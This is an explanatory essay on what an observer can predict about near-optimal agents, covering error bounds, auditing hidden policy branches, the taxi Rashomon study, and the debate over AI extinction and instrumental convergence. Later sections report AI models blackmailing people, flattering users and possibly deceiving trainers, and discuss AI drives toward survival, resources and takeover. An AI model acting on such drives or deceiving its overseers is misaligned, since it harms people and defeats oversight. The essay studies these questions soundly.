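Each policy in the last column loses exactly 1 point if the agent has the opportunity to carry it out. An observer who knows only that the agent is near-optimal therefore can't get a smaller limit. She learns nothing from the limit for the action that loses 0.01 points.

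The limit on costly errors applies to their combined probability. If the robot has ten ways of wrecking itself, each with a loss of at least 50, the 2% limit is for all ten together, not for each one, and it includes any that the observer hasn't thought of.

The losses from small variations also count toward the tolerance, but a huge number of these variations fit within it. Suppose the robot passes 100 shelves in a job without discounting, and taking the worse side of a shelf loses 0.01 points. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to choose the sides, and none of them loses more than 1 point. The observer can't predict which side the robot will take at any shelf, but she can still be at least 98% sure that it won't drive off the dock during the job.

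### When an agent will avoid a failure

The forecast about the dock depends on the fact that the robot can leave it only by taking an action that loses 50 points. Many failures, however, involve luck. Suppose a shortcut along the edge of the dock gains the robot 0.45 points per trip but carries a 1% chance of falling off. That risk lowers its score by 0.5 points on average, so the gap is only 0.05. At a tolerance of 1, a near-optimal robot may use the shortcut 20 times on average, which gives it a 20% chance of falling at some point.

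If the shortcut saves 0.6 points, using it is optimal. A robot that makes no errors will then take it every time, and after 100 trips it has a 63% chance of having fallen. To predict that the robot won't fall, the observer needs to know both that a fall is terrible for it and that avoiding the risk loses it fewer points than taking the risk does on average. The passenger has good reason to think this about his friend, who can avoid missing the flight by driving for half an hour.

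Agents can also fail gradually. The robot might miss an important deadline through 100 short delays that each lose half a point, so that no single action has a gap close to 50. The observer should then apply the tolerance to the whole run. If the warehouse is deterministic, a run can end 50 points short only because of the robot's actions, whether through one error or many, and a near-optimal robot can have such runs at most 2% of the time.

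### Costs to people, late errors and rare situations

A gap measures only what the agent loses. Suppose the robot can park across a fire exit and loses 0.01 points to extra driving if it does. The exit might matter a great deal to the people in the building, but the limit on blocking it is 100, the same as for passing a shelf on the wrong side. If parking there instead gains the robot 5 points, then at a tolerance of 1 it will leave the exit clear at most 20% of the time. Yampolskiy's objection that a known outcome doesn't make the path to it safe is correct for harms like these. A designer can subtract 50 points for a blocked exit, but this changes the forecast only if the robot's own goal ends up including the penalty.

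Discounting weakens the limit for errors that come late. An action at step t counts only γᵗ as much as one at the start, so the limit on the probability of an error with loss Δ at that step rises to ε/(γᵗΔ). For the dock, with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 2% at the start, 5.5% at step 100 and 41% at step 300. From step 390 on it exceeds 1 and is useless. No argument from the same premises could rule out an error at step 500, because a loss of 50 then counts as only a third of a point at the start, and a robot that plans to drive off the dock at that step is still near-optimal.

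The observer can apply the 2% tolerance again at step 500 if she has reason to believe that the robot will be near-optimal from that step onward. Leike defines an ε-optimal policy as one that loses less than ε after every possible history, and notes that a small loss at the start doesn't guarantee this. A policy that achieves exactly the best value from the start must take optimal actions after every history it can reach, but this no longer holds if any loss is allowed.

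A near-optimal policy can still make costly errors in rare situations. Suppose a fire alarm sounds on one day in a thousand, each day is a separate job, and the robot always responds by driving off the dock. It loses 50/1000 = 0.05 points a day on average, which is well within the tolerance. In a situation that arises with probability p, the probability of a costly error is at most ε/(pΔ). Here that limit is 20, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The observer learns something about how the robot responds to an alarm only if alarms happen on more than 2% of days. If alarms never happen, the robot's response to them has no effect on its policy's value.

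Kakade and Langford describe the same problem for an agent that is learning. Its average performance from the start hardly changes when it improves in states it is unlikely to reach, even if it needs those improvements to get close to the best value. They illustrate the difficulty of learning about such states with a row of 50 states in which two of the three actions move the agent away from its goal. An agent choosing at random would take about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it can't learn from experience which actions are better.

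### Policies trained to be different

Even if a task has many near-optimal policies in theory, a learning system may not be able to find very different ones. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) introduced SMERL, a reinforcement-learning method designed to learn a set of different solutions to a single task. This is meant to make the agent more robust, because if conditions change, it can try its policies one after another and keep one that still works. For example, a delivery robot that has learned two good routes can use the second when someone closes a door on the first. SMERL performed better under a range of changed conditions than earlier methods for learning diverse policies.

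This is some evidence that sets of near-optimal policies contain usefully different behaviour, and that policies which do equally well in one environment may perform very differently in another. It isn't evidence of how much variety ordinary training produces, because SMERL rewards variety. Its developers also leave open how many different policies a given task needs.

### Identical taxis that later diverge

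Even policies that behave identically may not be interchangeable. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the *Rashomon effect* when many different models fit the same data about equally well. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for a stricter version, in which policies trained on the same data take the same actions but work differently inside. They trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi that must pick up passengers and deliver them without running out of fuel.

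The researchers first used a program called Storm to compute an optimal policy for completing five jobs. They recorded its action in every state and trained networks to imitate those records, changing only the random seed between networks. They then traced every state that each policy could reach and every transition between those states, and compared the results, because watching a few drives can't establish that two policies behave identically when passengers appear at random places.

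Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups, all of which sometimes or always failed. Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs of the 82 successful networks by how strongly a small change in each would affect the output. The rankings they print for 21 of these networks differ somewhat. The signal that the task is over is always first, and fuel is always second or third, but the positions of the passenger's location and destination vary more.

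The researchers then took five of the identical policies and asked for more jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all of them:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

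The taxis' failures on the longer tasks were avoidable, since an optimal policy for those tasks completes all ten jobs with certainty. When the simulation stops after five jobs, what a policy would do on a sixth doesn't affect its performance, so the policies need not agree about it. An observer who inferred from perfect performance that the taxis "want to deliver passengers" would have predicted that they would keep delivering them. On seven jobs, she would have been right about one policy, nearly right about another, and mostly or completely wrong about the other three.

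The study covers one small environment, and its networks learned by imitation instead of by maximizing a reward. It doesn't show that the rankings could have been used to predict which taxi would fail first, and Gross and colleagues leave the link between particular rankings and particular changes to future work. But it shows that testing behaviour exhaustively under one set of conditions can leave a lot unknown about behaviour under different conditions.

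Each of the five policies eventually chose a wrong action, but a right action was always among their choices. If the taxi may take any action that at least one of the policies would take in its current state, some way of choosing among those actions completes all ten jobs with certainty. Finding the right sequence still required a model checker, a program that works through all the possibilities, but it only had to consider 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

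### Searching for a hidden difference

If the agent's goal doesn't determine its behaviour, an auditor can question the agent, but this isn't always practical. In the hidden-branch example from Shihab and colleagues, each of M equally rewarded policies takes an unusual action on a different branch. That action has a gap of zero, so the ε/Δ limit doesn't constrain it.

The auditor's difficulty comes from how little each answer can reveal. Let b be the largest number of candidates that could give an unusual answer to any one question. After n questions, at most nb candidates have had a chance to give themselves away. If all the candidates were equally likely to begin with, the agent's policy is one of these with probability at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it. Otherwise she has to guess among the remaining M − nb. Her chance of success is therefore at most

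nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M

In the hidden-branch example, b is 1 because a question about one branch can expose only one policy. With 1,024 candidate policies and 100 questions, the auditor's chance of success is at most 101/1024, or just under 10%. If each question could expose ten candidates, a 90% chance of success would require at least 93 questions instead of 921.

The paper's title describes such audits as "exponentially hard" because the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of *bits* needed to specify the agent's policy (10 bits for 1,024 policies). The number of questions is proportional to the number of policies, and each added bit doubles the number of policies, so it roughly doubles the number of questions.

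An audit can be easy even when there are many near-optimal policies. On a grid of eight by eight squares, an agent walking from one corner to the opposite one can choose among 3,432 shortest paths. An auditor can ask what the agent does in the starting square, then ask the same about each square it reaches, and she will know the whole path after 14 questions. This grid has more than three times as many candidates as the example with 1,024 but needs far fewer questions. Half the paths begin by going right and half by going down, so the answer about the first square rules out 1,716 of them.

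The hard case also assumes that the auditor can only ask questions. An auditor who could read the agent's program might find the branch immediately. Shihab and colleagues built the example to isolate the difficulty, and they don't claim that ordinary environments look like it.

Many auditors don't need to know exactly which policy an agent follows, and some only want to know how common the unusual action is. If an auditor checks 300 branches at random and never sees it, she can be about 95% confident that the agent takes it on fewer than 1% of branches. That may be reassuring when the action is a nuisance, but not when a single occurrence would be a disaster, or when somebody could deliberately send the agent down a branch where it takes the action.

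For actions that lose the agent points, she can combine the audit with the tolerance. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely branches, and an error on a branch loses the agent 50 points if it enters that branch. An agent that makes this error on 20 branches loses 20 × 50/1000 = 1 point on average. With a tolerance of 1 point, it can make the error on at most 20 branches, but these can be any 20, so she still has to search to find them.

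All these figures are for an agent that reports its full probabilities for every action. Auditing is harder when the auditor sees only individual actions. In one of the paper's calculations, an agent normally takes an action 50% of the time, but in one of 64 places it does so 52% of the time. Detecting this reliably takes on the order of 160,000 observations, because the auditor has to distinguish the difference from chance at every place. Large changes are easier to detect. Shihab and colleagues trained agents on a simple version of the video game Breakout and considered swapping the agent's usual action for a bad one on a single screen out of 1,000. The theoretical minimum for detecting the swap is on the order of 300 observations, but they estimate that a practical scanning method would need nearly 10,000.

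### What the training process adds

An observer who knows how an agent learned may be able to narrow the range of behaviour that its goal leaves open, for instance by getting the tolerance from a guarantee about the learning algorithm. If an agent's expected regret over 1,000 attempts is at most 200 points, the result of Zhang and colleagues implies that the agent will make, on average, at most four errors in those attempts that each lose 50 points or more. For one version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, they prove that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Large errors therefore become rarer as the agent learns. These guarantees apply when the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which isn't possible for a large neural network.

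Knowing which situations the agent trained in also helps. Suppose the robot's trainers started one training job in ten with a fire alarm, and it now loses at most 1 point on average across all these jobs. Its average loss in the alarm jobs can't be more than 10, since they are a tenth of the total and the other jobs can't have a negative loss. The observer can then conclude that its chance of driving off the dock during an alarm is at most 10/50 = 20%. When alarms sounded once in a thousand days, she couldn't put any limit on this chance. To lower the limit to 2%, she would need to know that the robot loses at most 1 point on average in the alarm jobs alone.

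Kakade and Langford similarly recommend that designers start the agent in states spread widely across the environment, as their algorithm does, so that the agent trains more on unlikely ones. The algorithm's guarantee weakens in proportion to the worst mismatch between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often the agent visited it in training. An observer could look for such mismatches to find the situations where her forecasts are least reliable.

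Training data can also settle choices that the goal leaves open. The goal of completing five jobs presumably allows some variety in the taxi's movements, but all the networks imitated the same expert. Someone with the expert's records could have predicted every move that 82 of the 100 networks made. Running the training 100 times also gives "most near-optimal policies" a clear meaning, because it samples policies from the process that produces them. The 82% figure doesn't apply to other training recipes, or to the longer tasks on which the five policies disagreed. Someone would have to run those tasks to find out what the policies do.

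A trainer can also make the agent easier to predict by choosing among the good policies in advance. Shihab and colleagues propose penalizing a policy's score in proportion to the distance between its occupancy measure and that of a trusted policy. This distance ranges from 0 for identical occupancy measures to 1 for ones that don't overlap. If the penalty is λ times the distance and the trusted policy is optimal, any policy whose penalized score is within α of the best must be within a distance of α/λ from the trusted policy.

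In a test on a six-by-six grid with 252 shortest paths and α = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.02 leaves 16 acceptable paths, 0.05 leaves two, and 0.1 leaves only the trusted path, so an observer who knew that path could predict every step. Rewarding the agent for acting at random, which is common in reinforcement learning, doesn't settle ties in the same way, because two fixed paths with equal rewards get the same bonus. The method depends on having a policy that is both optimal and trustworthy, and in a large system it may be hard even to measure how far the agent has moved from that policy.

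## Predicting the final outcome without the path

Most observers have no trusted policy to compare an agent with and can't follow its route, but they may still be able to predict where it will end up. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can be sure of arriving because many roads lead there, the friend will correct a wrong turn, and no other destination would suit the friend nearly as well. If any of these stops being true, the prediction can fail.

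Suppose a courier has to take a parcel to a clinic across a river with five bridges, and the city closes each bridge on 30% of days, independently of the others. If she picks one bridge in advance and gives up when she finds it closed, she arrives on 70% of days. If she turns back and tries the others, she fails only when all five are closed, which happens on 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of days. An observer who can't say which bridge she will cross can still be 99.8% sure that she will arrive. This confidence depends on the spare bridges, her willingness to turn back, and the independence of the closures. If a flood closes every bridge on 2% of days, the observer can never be more than 98% sure, however many bridges there are.

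If a second clinic would accept the parcel on the same terms, the observer can still predict that the courier will deliver it, but not to which clinic. To predict the address, she needs to know that delivering to any other address would leave the courier worse off by much more than the tolerance.

### How correction makes later positions easier to predict

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, because small errors add up. Correction can reverse this. Suppose an observer knows a boat's distance from the middle of a channel only to within about 20 metres, and at each step the wind pushes it about another metre in a random direction. Both figures are standard deviations, a measure of typical error. A helmsman halves the boat's distance from the middle at each step, before the wind acts. The square of the standard deviation, v, then changes from one step to the next by the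 rule

v → v/4 + 1

If the boat drifts without a helmsman, the rule is v → v + 1. The observer's uncertainty, in metres, is:

| Step | With a helmsman | Drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 102 |

As she predicts further ahead, she becomes surer of where the steered boat will be and less sure of where the drifting one will be. But her confidence about the steered boat grows only over the first few steps, and she is as sure of its position at step 10 as at step 10,000.

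### Starting points that lead to the same place

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint uses this kind of convergence to define optimization. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any point in a large set of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the simple example of a swinging pendulum, which ends at its lowest point wherever it starts.

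Flint's larger example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. An observer can therefore predict the finished house without predicting the order of the work. But every basin of attraction has limits, and if the intruder destroys the materials or kills the builders, the chamber no longer tends toward a finished house.

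The essay also compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that wants it at the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball if it were alone, but a capable robot would lift it over. However, the robot also introduces a new vulnerability, because a tiny change to its memory could give it a different destination, while no tiny change to a ball would make it roll somewhere else. Predicting where a robot will finish therefore requires being right about its goal.

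Observers can easily overestimate a basin. Flint gives a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it recovers and prints the same answer. The essay counts every number the computer can represent as part of the basin, but with the step size in the printed code this is wrong:

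| Guess | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 |
| 15 | 1.414 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.414 |
| 20 | −1.414 |
| 22 | 1.414 |
| 23 | The guess grows without limit |

The square of −1.414 is also 2, so the program has two equally good endpoints, and the starting guess determines which one it reaches. If the starting guess is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If it is above about 15.9, the first adjustment overshoots zero, and the guess may change sign several times before it settles. Above about 22.4, each overshoot is bigger than the last. Someone who had tried only starting guesses from 1 to 15 would have seen the program reach 1.414 every time and would have wrongly expected the same from 20.

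### Chess ratings and handicaps

In chess, an observer can put a number on how predictable the endpoint is. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
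| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

The entries for 27 and 50 come from real versions of the chess program Stockfish. Its developers report that version 16.1 gained up to 27 points over version 16, and that version 16 gained up to 50 over version 15. All these programs would beat almost any person, but an observer who knows only that one is 27 points stronger than another can say little about which will win a game. Each program corrects for disturbances, but here the disturbances are the moves of an opponent that is almost as good.

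It is safer to predict that the new version won't lose a pair of games than that it will win one. Stockfish 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. If that ratio and the 50 points describe the same match, and every decided pair consisted of one win and one draw, then it won about 31% of the pairs, lost 3% and tied the other 66%. A prediction that it wouldn't lose a given pair would therefore be right about 97% of the time.

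A handicap can make the winner hard to predict even when the players are far apart in skill. Suppose a player has an 800-point rating advantage, and starting without a certain piece hurts her as much as losing h points would. Her expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.91 if h is 400, to 0.50 if h is 800, and to 0.24 if h is 1,000. The value of the piece alone doesn't determine h, because a beginner may soon blunder an extra knight back, while a master will probably keep it and win. Finding h for a particular kind of opponent requires playing the handicap games.

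Skill also can't overcome some handicaps at all. A player left with only a king can never checkmate anyone, so in Flint's terms she starts outside the basin, and her chance of winning is zero however large d is. The Elo formula would still put her chance close to 1 when d is large, because it doesn't include the position.

### Why the ice melts

An ice cube in hot water has a predictable endpoint for a different reason. If someone drops 10 grams of ice at 0 °C into 200 grams of water at 60 °C and no heat escapes, the ice will melt and the water will end up at about 53 °C. It takes 334 joules to melt a gram of ice and 4.18 to warm a gram of water by one degree, so the final temperature T comes from setting the heat that the hot water loses equal to the heat that the ice gains:

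200 × 4.18 × (60 − T) = 10 × 334 + 10 × 4.18 × T

This gives T = 53.3 without any information about any molecule's path. The ice melts because almost all the ways to arrange the molecules with that total energy look like lukewarm water. Even with only 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half is about 1 in 10³⁰, and the chance that the left half holds between 40 and 60 of them is 96%. A cup of water has so many more molecules that noticeable exceptions essentially never happen.

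No agent is steering the ice toward that temperature. If someone puts the cube in a well-insulated flask before lowering it into the water, it will stay frozen for a long time, because nothing in the cup will act to get around the flask. In chess, by contrast, a win is predictable only for a player who is trying to win, because almost every sequence of random moves, like RandomBlue's, loses to a strong opponent.

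An observer can therefore have different kinds of grounds for predicting an endpoint. To predict the ice, she needs to know that almost all paths lead to the same place and that the molecules are not especially likely to follow the rare exceptions. To predict the chess game, she needs to know the player's goal and strength. If someone reprogrammed Stockfish to lose as quickly as possible, the forecast would reverse.

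### When the middle is easier to predict than the end

Sometimes the middle of a path is the predictable part. Economists proved results of this kind about long-term growth and called them *turnpike theorems*, after the American toll roads. On a long trip, a driver usually does best to get onto the fast road, stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the destination, wherever the trip starts and ends.

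Suppose a robot begins its shift at a charging station and has to finish at any one of five stations, each ten periods' travel from a workshop. It earns 1 point for each period in the workshop and 0.5 for each period anywhere else, including while traveling. It can go straight to the workshop and stay until it has just enough time to reach a station. This plan spends 20 periods away from the workshop, so it loses 10 points compared with being there throughout, and an optimal plan can't lose more than that.

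Call this maximum total loss K, and let c be the least the robot loses in any period away from the workshop. The division that limited costly errors then limits N, the number of periods it spends away:

N ≤ K/c

Here the limit is 10/0.5 = 20 periods, so an optimal robot is in the workshop for at least 980 periods of a 1,000-period shift, and it is away for at most 20 even in a shift of a million. The observer can predict nearly all of the shift and still have no idea which of the five stations the robot will finish at.

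A tolerance of 1 point raises K to 11 and the limit to 22 periods. The robot could use the two extra periods for a brief trip out of the workshop at almost any time, so the observer knows how much of the shift it spends there better than she knows where it is at a given moment. If the shift lasts only 20 periods, the limit rules out nothing. If two workshops earn the same number of points, the robot loses none by being in the other one, so the observer can at best predict that it will be in one of the two.

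In many economic problems, a period away from the steady state may look like a gain. A fishing fleet, for example, can earn more than its best sustainable income for a while by catching fish faster than they reproduce. Proofs deal with this by setting a price on the stock and charging the fleet for what it uses up. If the whole stock is worth at most B, this adds at most B to K, and the limit still doesn't grow with the length of the plan.

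### Does advanced AI have an endpoint like these?

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not. They think human extinction is such an outcome if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a machine much more capable than people. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, had already attacked this kind of reasoning in comments on the 2024 communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, and said several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development.

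Barnett called the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points a "cop-out", because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason. One commenter answered that we can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single day, and that the climate in 2040 is still easier to predict than the climate in 2100. He was right about the comparison, but the thread also included better examples of predictable endpoints. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say whether it will decay in the next minute, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour, because the chance that it lasts that long is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸.

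Barnett agreed that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. But he objected that chemists have strong theory and evidence for expecting a reaction to settle into a particular state, and he had seen no comparable argument for what happens after advanced AI. Even if there were such a state, someone would still need to show that everybody would die in it. I think he is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove, though his objection isn't evidence that they are wrong.

 

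A commenter asked Barnett why he wouldn't accept the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that will beat a person who can't predict its moves. Barnett answered that the analogy leaves too much unstated. Chess has two sides, and one side's win is the other's loss. He asked why all people should count as one player and all AIs as the other, and whether an AI would want to win at all. He also asked what winning would mean, since an AI could end up with more resources than people without killing anyone.

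Ratings can measure Stockfish's advantage because it has played a huge number of games from a standard starting position. There is no such record for people against a superintelligence, and the starting position is in dispute, since people would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. An AI with a large enough advantage in skill might overcome that handicap, as a strong chess player can give a beginner a queen and still win. But we can't tell from chess how large an advantage the AI would need.

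In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish steers toward checkmate and "funnels reality toward that singular end" whatever its opponent tries. But they call the destination a free parameter, meaning that skill alone doesn't determine where an AI will end up. Two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, while two that are equally good at steering may steer to entirely different places, like generals on opposite sides of a war.

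Their forecast therefore has to be that people die as a side effect of nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have, not that it will reach one particular goal. Part of their case resembles the ice cube more than the chess game, because it relies on counting possibilities. They argue that most of the goals that could lead an AI to act friendly now would have terrible results if a much more capable AI pursued them. Experiments support counting arrangements in physics, but "most" goals has to mean most after weighting each goal by how likely training is to produce it, and a long list of dangerous goals doesn't show how likely each one is.

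*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) answers this argument with an example. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or may be trying to poison everyone, and one could list many more bad motives than good ones. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody takes the list seriously. The example is a good reply to an argument that only counts possibilities, but it is less reassuring about AI, because people know much more about why other people bake than about what training does to a machine's goals.

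Barnett and his two colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think training is more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and his colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, because a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

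### Should a theory of the end predict anything on the way?

Barnett also complained in 2024 that people at the institute rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster. A commenter sympathetic to this point argued that knowing an endpoint usually lets people predict some of what comes before it, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it before the impact, even if she can't say what colour it is. People who predicted millions of COVID-19 infections by the fifth month also had a figure for the second month.

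Another commenter offered Leonardo da Vinci as an exception. Leonardo guessed that people would be able to fly because birds can, long before anyone had a working design, and his guess didn't depend on the details of one. The commenter thought superintelligence was similar. They argued that intelligence is physically possible, that people probably haven't reached its limit, and that a much greater intelligence could transform the world. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but pointed out that this is a much weaker claim than an 80% chance of doom. Leonardo could infer from birds that human flight was possible, but not when it would happen or whether people would use it to drop bombs.

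The examples with well-understood endpoints mostly support asking for intermediate predictions. An observer of the steered boat has a good idea of where it will be after ten steps. Someone who knows the atom's half-life can say that it has a 50% chance of decaying within a minute and a 75% chance within two, and can test these figures on other atoms. Under Flint's definition, a system steering toward an outcome should get around an obstacle placed in its way, which can also be tested. A forecaster who is confident about the outcome should at least be able to give probabilities for some earlier events.

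Those predictions may not be useful as warnings. One commenter noted that a correct model could fail to predict when advanced AI will arrive, and that the signs it does predict might appear only after it is too late to act. Another predicted, based on their own views, that there will still be no clear theory of how to align AI. Many people who expect things to go well would predict this too, so it does little to show who is right.

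### What would count as evidence

In a comment on MIRI's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that if MIRI's staff had become more confident in their views by observing the world, those views must have been testable all along. A person's present confidence has to equal the average of their confidence after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. An observation can therefore support a theory only if its absence would count against the theory. Suppose someone gives a theory a 60% chance, and there is a 75% chance of an observation that would raise this to 70%. If the observation doesn't occur, their confidence has to fall to 30%, because 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60.

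Someone replied that a mathematician can learn a new result overnight without observing anything. Turner agreed and said he had meant only empirical evidence. The institute's staff could have become more confident by thinking through arguments, but in that case their added confidence doesn't show that events have confirmed the theory.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, asked Barnett whether the same criticisms applied to him. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made many specific predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views were similar to the institute's but less extreme. So it seems possible to hold a theory like the institute's and still make predictions that others can check.

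After the two had talked in person, Kokotajlo wrote that a theory can't be unfalsifiable on its own. Calling it unfalsifiable can only mean that it makes the same predictions as some rival, at least up to a certain date, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. A critic in that position should say that he finds the rival more plausible for other reasons and expects no evidence to change his mind before that date. This applies equally to Barnett's estimate of less than 20% and to an estimate of 80%.

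Kokotajlo's point holds only when the predictions are the same. Suppose one theory gives a 90% chance that the next AI system will follow instructions well, and another gives 50% because it allows for either result. Each time a system does follow instructions, the odds in favor of the first theory are multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Ten independent successes multiply them by more than 350, even though none of the successes contradicts the second theory. If the second theory had also given 90%, for instance because it implies that even a dangerous AI would act helpful while it is weak, the ten successes would not change the odds.

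Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares revised a vague theory after the fact. They say the pair didn't foresee that systems as fluent as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and later said their theory had allowed for this all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes the same worry among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century critics, who noted that people could always adjust a hypothesis to fit the data. John Herschel and William Whewell held that correctly predicting something nobody has yet observed supports a hypothesis.

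The 2025 essay asks for predictions about earlier systems, not evidence from an actual superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to demand. The closest it finds to such predictions is a list of six kinds of incident in the book's online material, including a model that blackmailed people, models that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say these incidents are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human, and that such behaviour is rare.

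Both sides seem to claim too much from the list. An incident that fits human drives and alien drives equally well isn't evidence for one over the other. A reader also noted, when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the distinction may matter less than either side supposes. If one person became superintelligent, their ordinary selfish preferences could be disastrous for everyone else.

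Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Barnett and colleagues about whether we can learn anything about the last AI system from earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, though the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near able to take over the world, and they argue that people would have a chance to find and fix problems in AIs with that much power. They cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much better at following instructions as the company released them and corrected faults.

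That record shows that repeated correction has worked on systems that couldn't resist it. Whether it keeps working depends on whether faults show up while people can still fix them. In the square-root program, every guess from 1 to 15 gave the right answer, but an observer couldn't have predicted from those results what happened at 20. An observer who could inspect the code would have found the change at 15.9 without trying any guesses.

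Some forum readers rejected the demand for empirical evidence. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that if someone can describe how a system could deceive its trainers, there is already reason to worry that a future system will do it. This is a fair reason to take the possibility seriously. But the conclusion of a logical argument is only as certain as its premises, and one premise here is about which goals training produces, which logic alone can't establish.

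## Predicting resource acquisition and survival: the power-seeking theorems

The dispute over superintelligence depends partly on what an observer can predict about an agent whose goal she doesn't know. In the earlier examples, the observer knew the goal. The passenger knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, and the observer at the depot knew what each route was worth to the driver. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't work out the set of near-optimal policies, but she can consider many goals the agent might have and ask whether the near-optimal policies for most of them share a feature.

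Suppose a stranger lands in a foreign country. She may have come to visit her sister, sell machinery or climb a mountain, and each goal leads to a different itinerary. Whichever goal she has, she will probably keep her passport and her money. This prediction can be wrong even if she plans perfectly, because she may have one of the few goals that a passport doesn't help with.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

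Stephen Omohundro made this kind of forecast about AI in two papers in 2008. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise his argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources, so a system with a harmless goal could still do a lot of harm while pursuing it. Omohundro called these incentives "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

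The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis is that some things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that survives can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without feeling an urge to, because filing saves them trouble whatever their other goals are.

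He adds several exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. Software that can copy itself may have little need for any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient ways to gather or use them, or for one whose equally powerful rivals have already taken what was available.

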